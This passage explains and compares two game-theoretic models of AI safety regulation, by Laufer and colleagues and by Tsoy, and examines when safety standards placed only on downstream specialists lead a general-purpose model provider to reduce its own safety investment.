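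Setting a standard for the provider as well removes the problem, and strict standards for both can leave both better off, as in the last row. Each would be willing to invest more if the other did, but neither can rely on the other's promise to do so without regulation that makes it binding.

A single standard for many uses is harder to set. In a numerical example with three specialists in different fields, Laufer and colleagues find that a standard that applies only to specialists makes the products in two of the fields less safe. A regulator who knew only the average level of safety could therefore do harm in the fields that were already safer.

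The final safety level in this game is the sum of what the provider and the specialist add, as in a total-effort model, but the game differs from that model in other ways. The provider moves first. Each further unit of safety costs more than the last, while revenue rises by the same amount with every unit, so the specialist has no reason to make up for a provider who does less. Either side can also stop the project by refusing to take part.

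Tsoy attributes the absence of backfiring in the newer model to a more realistic treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The formulas suggest a more specific reason. Even without a rule, Tsoy's firms add to the provider's work until it reaches the level they want, so a standard below that level changes nothing. Laufer and colleagues' specialist does so only when a rule requires it, and that requirement allows the provider to cut back. Before imposing a standard on downstream firms alone, a regulator would therefore want to know how those firms respond when a provider releases a less safe model, but neither paper has data on this.
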